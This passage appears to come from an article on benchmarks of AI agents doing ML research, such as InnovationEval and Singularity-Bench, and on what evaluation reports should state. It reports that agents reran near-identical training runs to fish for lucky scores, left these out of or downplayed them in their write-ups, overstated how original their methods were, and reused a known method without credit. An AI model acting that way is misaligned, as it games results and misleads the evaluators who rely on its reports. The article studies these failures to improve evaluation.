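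*Singularity-Bench* (2026) removes the starting record in another way. In one of its six tasks, the agent gets only a minimal codebase and has 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs to design a language model of any size and architecture and train it from scratch. To catch models that cheat by looking at future text, the task also requires the trained model to complete 500 private passages by generating their last words.

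The agents have no internet access, so they can't download an existing solution. PreTrainBench also has agents train a model from scratch but allows internet access, which makes finding and adapting published methods part of the test. A strong agent will use known techniques in either test, but without internet access it is limited to those it remembers. A model that has memorized the speedrun could reproduce many of its tricks in both, though settings tuned for a 124-million-parameter model on other hardware may not transfer well. Tests like these help measure whether an agent can put together a good training recipe, but they provide less evidence about whether it can improve one that experts have already refined.

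### InnovationEval and the cost of staying current

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is meant to measure invention by starting agents at the point just before a known discovery. That discovery is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique from a January 2026 paper in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage after a model's main training. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing baseline.

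The test allows agents to build on known methods but gives them little credit for copying. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. By a generous estimate, its gain was 35 percent of SDPO's, but its method also slowed training. At similar running times, the part of the gain that counted under the rules reached 15 percent, the figure Owen and Bye give as the best result.

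Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 said the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents also overstated how original the methods were. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would have recorded two successes.

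Newer models released before Epoch AI finished its write-up showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but didn't credit the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents still had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

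InnovationEval ran into the same trade-off as the speedrun. The SDPO paper was a clean reference for only a few months. Epoch AI plans to repeat the method, and using a newer paper would restore the test for current models. But the new paper's discovery may be much easier or harder to make, so achieving 30 percent of its gain wouldn't necessarily be a better result than achieving 15 percent of SDPO's. To compare the two rounds, Epoch AI would have to run some of the same models on both papers.

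### What a report should state

Readers can correct for many weaknesses in a test if they know where the agent started and what it could have known. A report should give:

- the track, rules, hardware and target, including any changes the evaluator made
- the number and date of the starting record, and its time on the evaluator's machines
- the frontier on the day of the run
- how many earlier records credit agents
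- each model's training cutoff, and what the memorization probes found
- what the agent could read during the run, and when people intervened
- the harness, the budget and the actual spending
- how many runs each model had and the result of every run
- the confirmed gain, the number of repeat timings and the human reference
- the changes behind the gain, with any that resemble later records.
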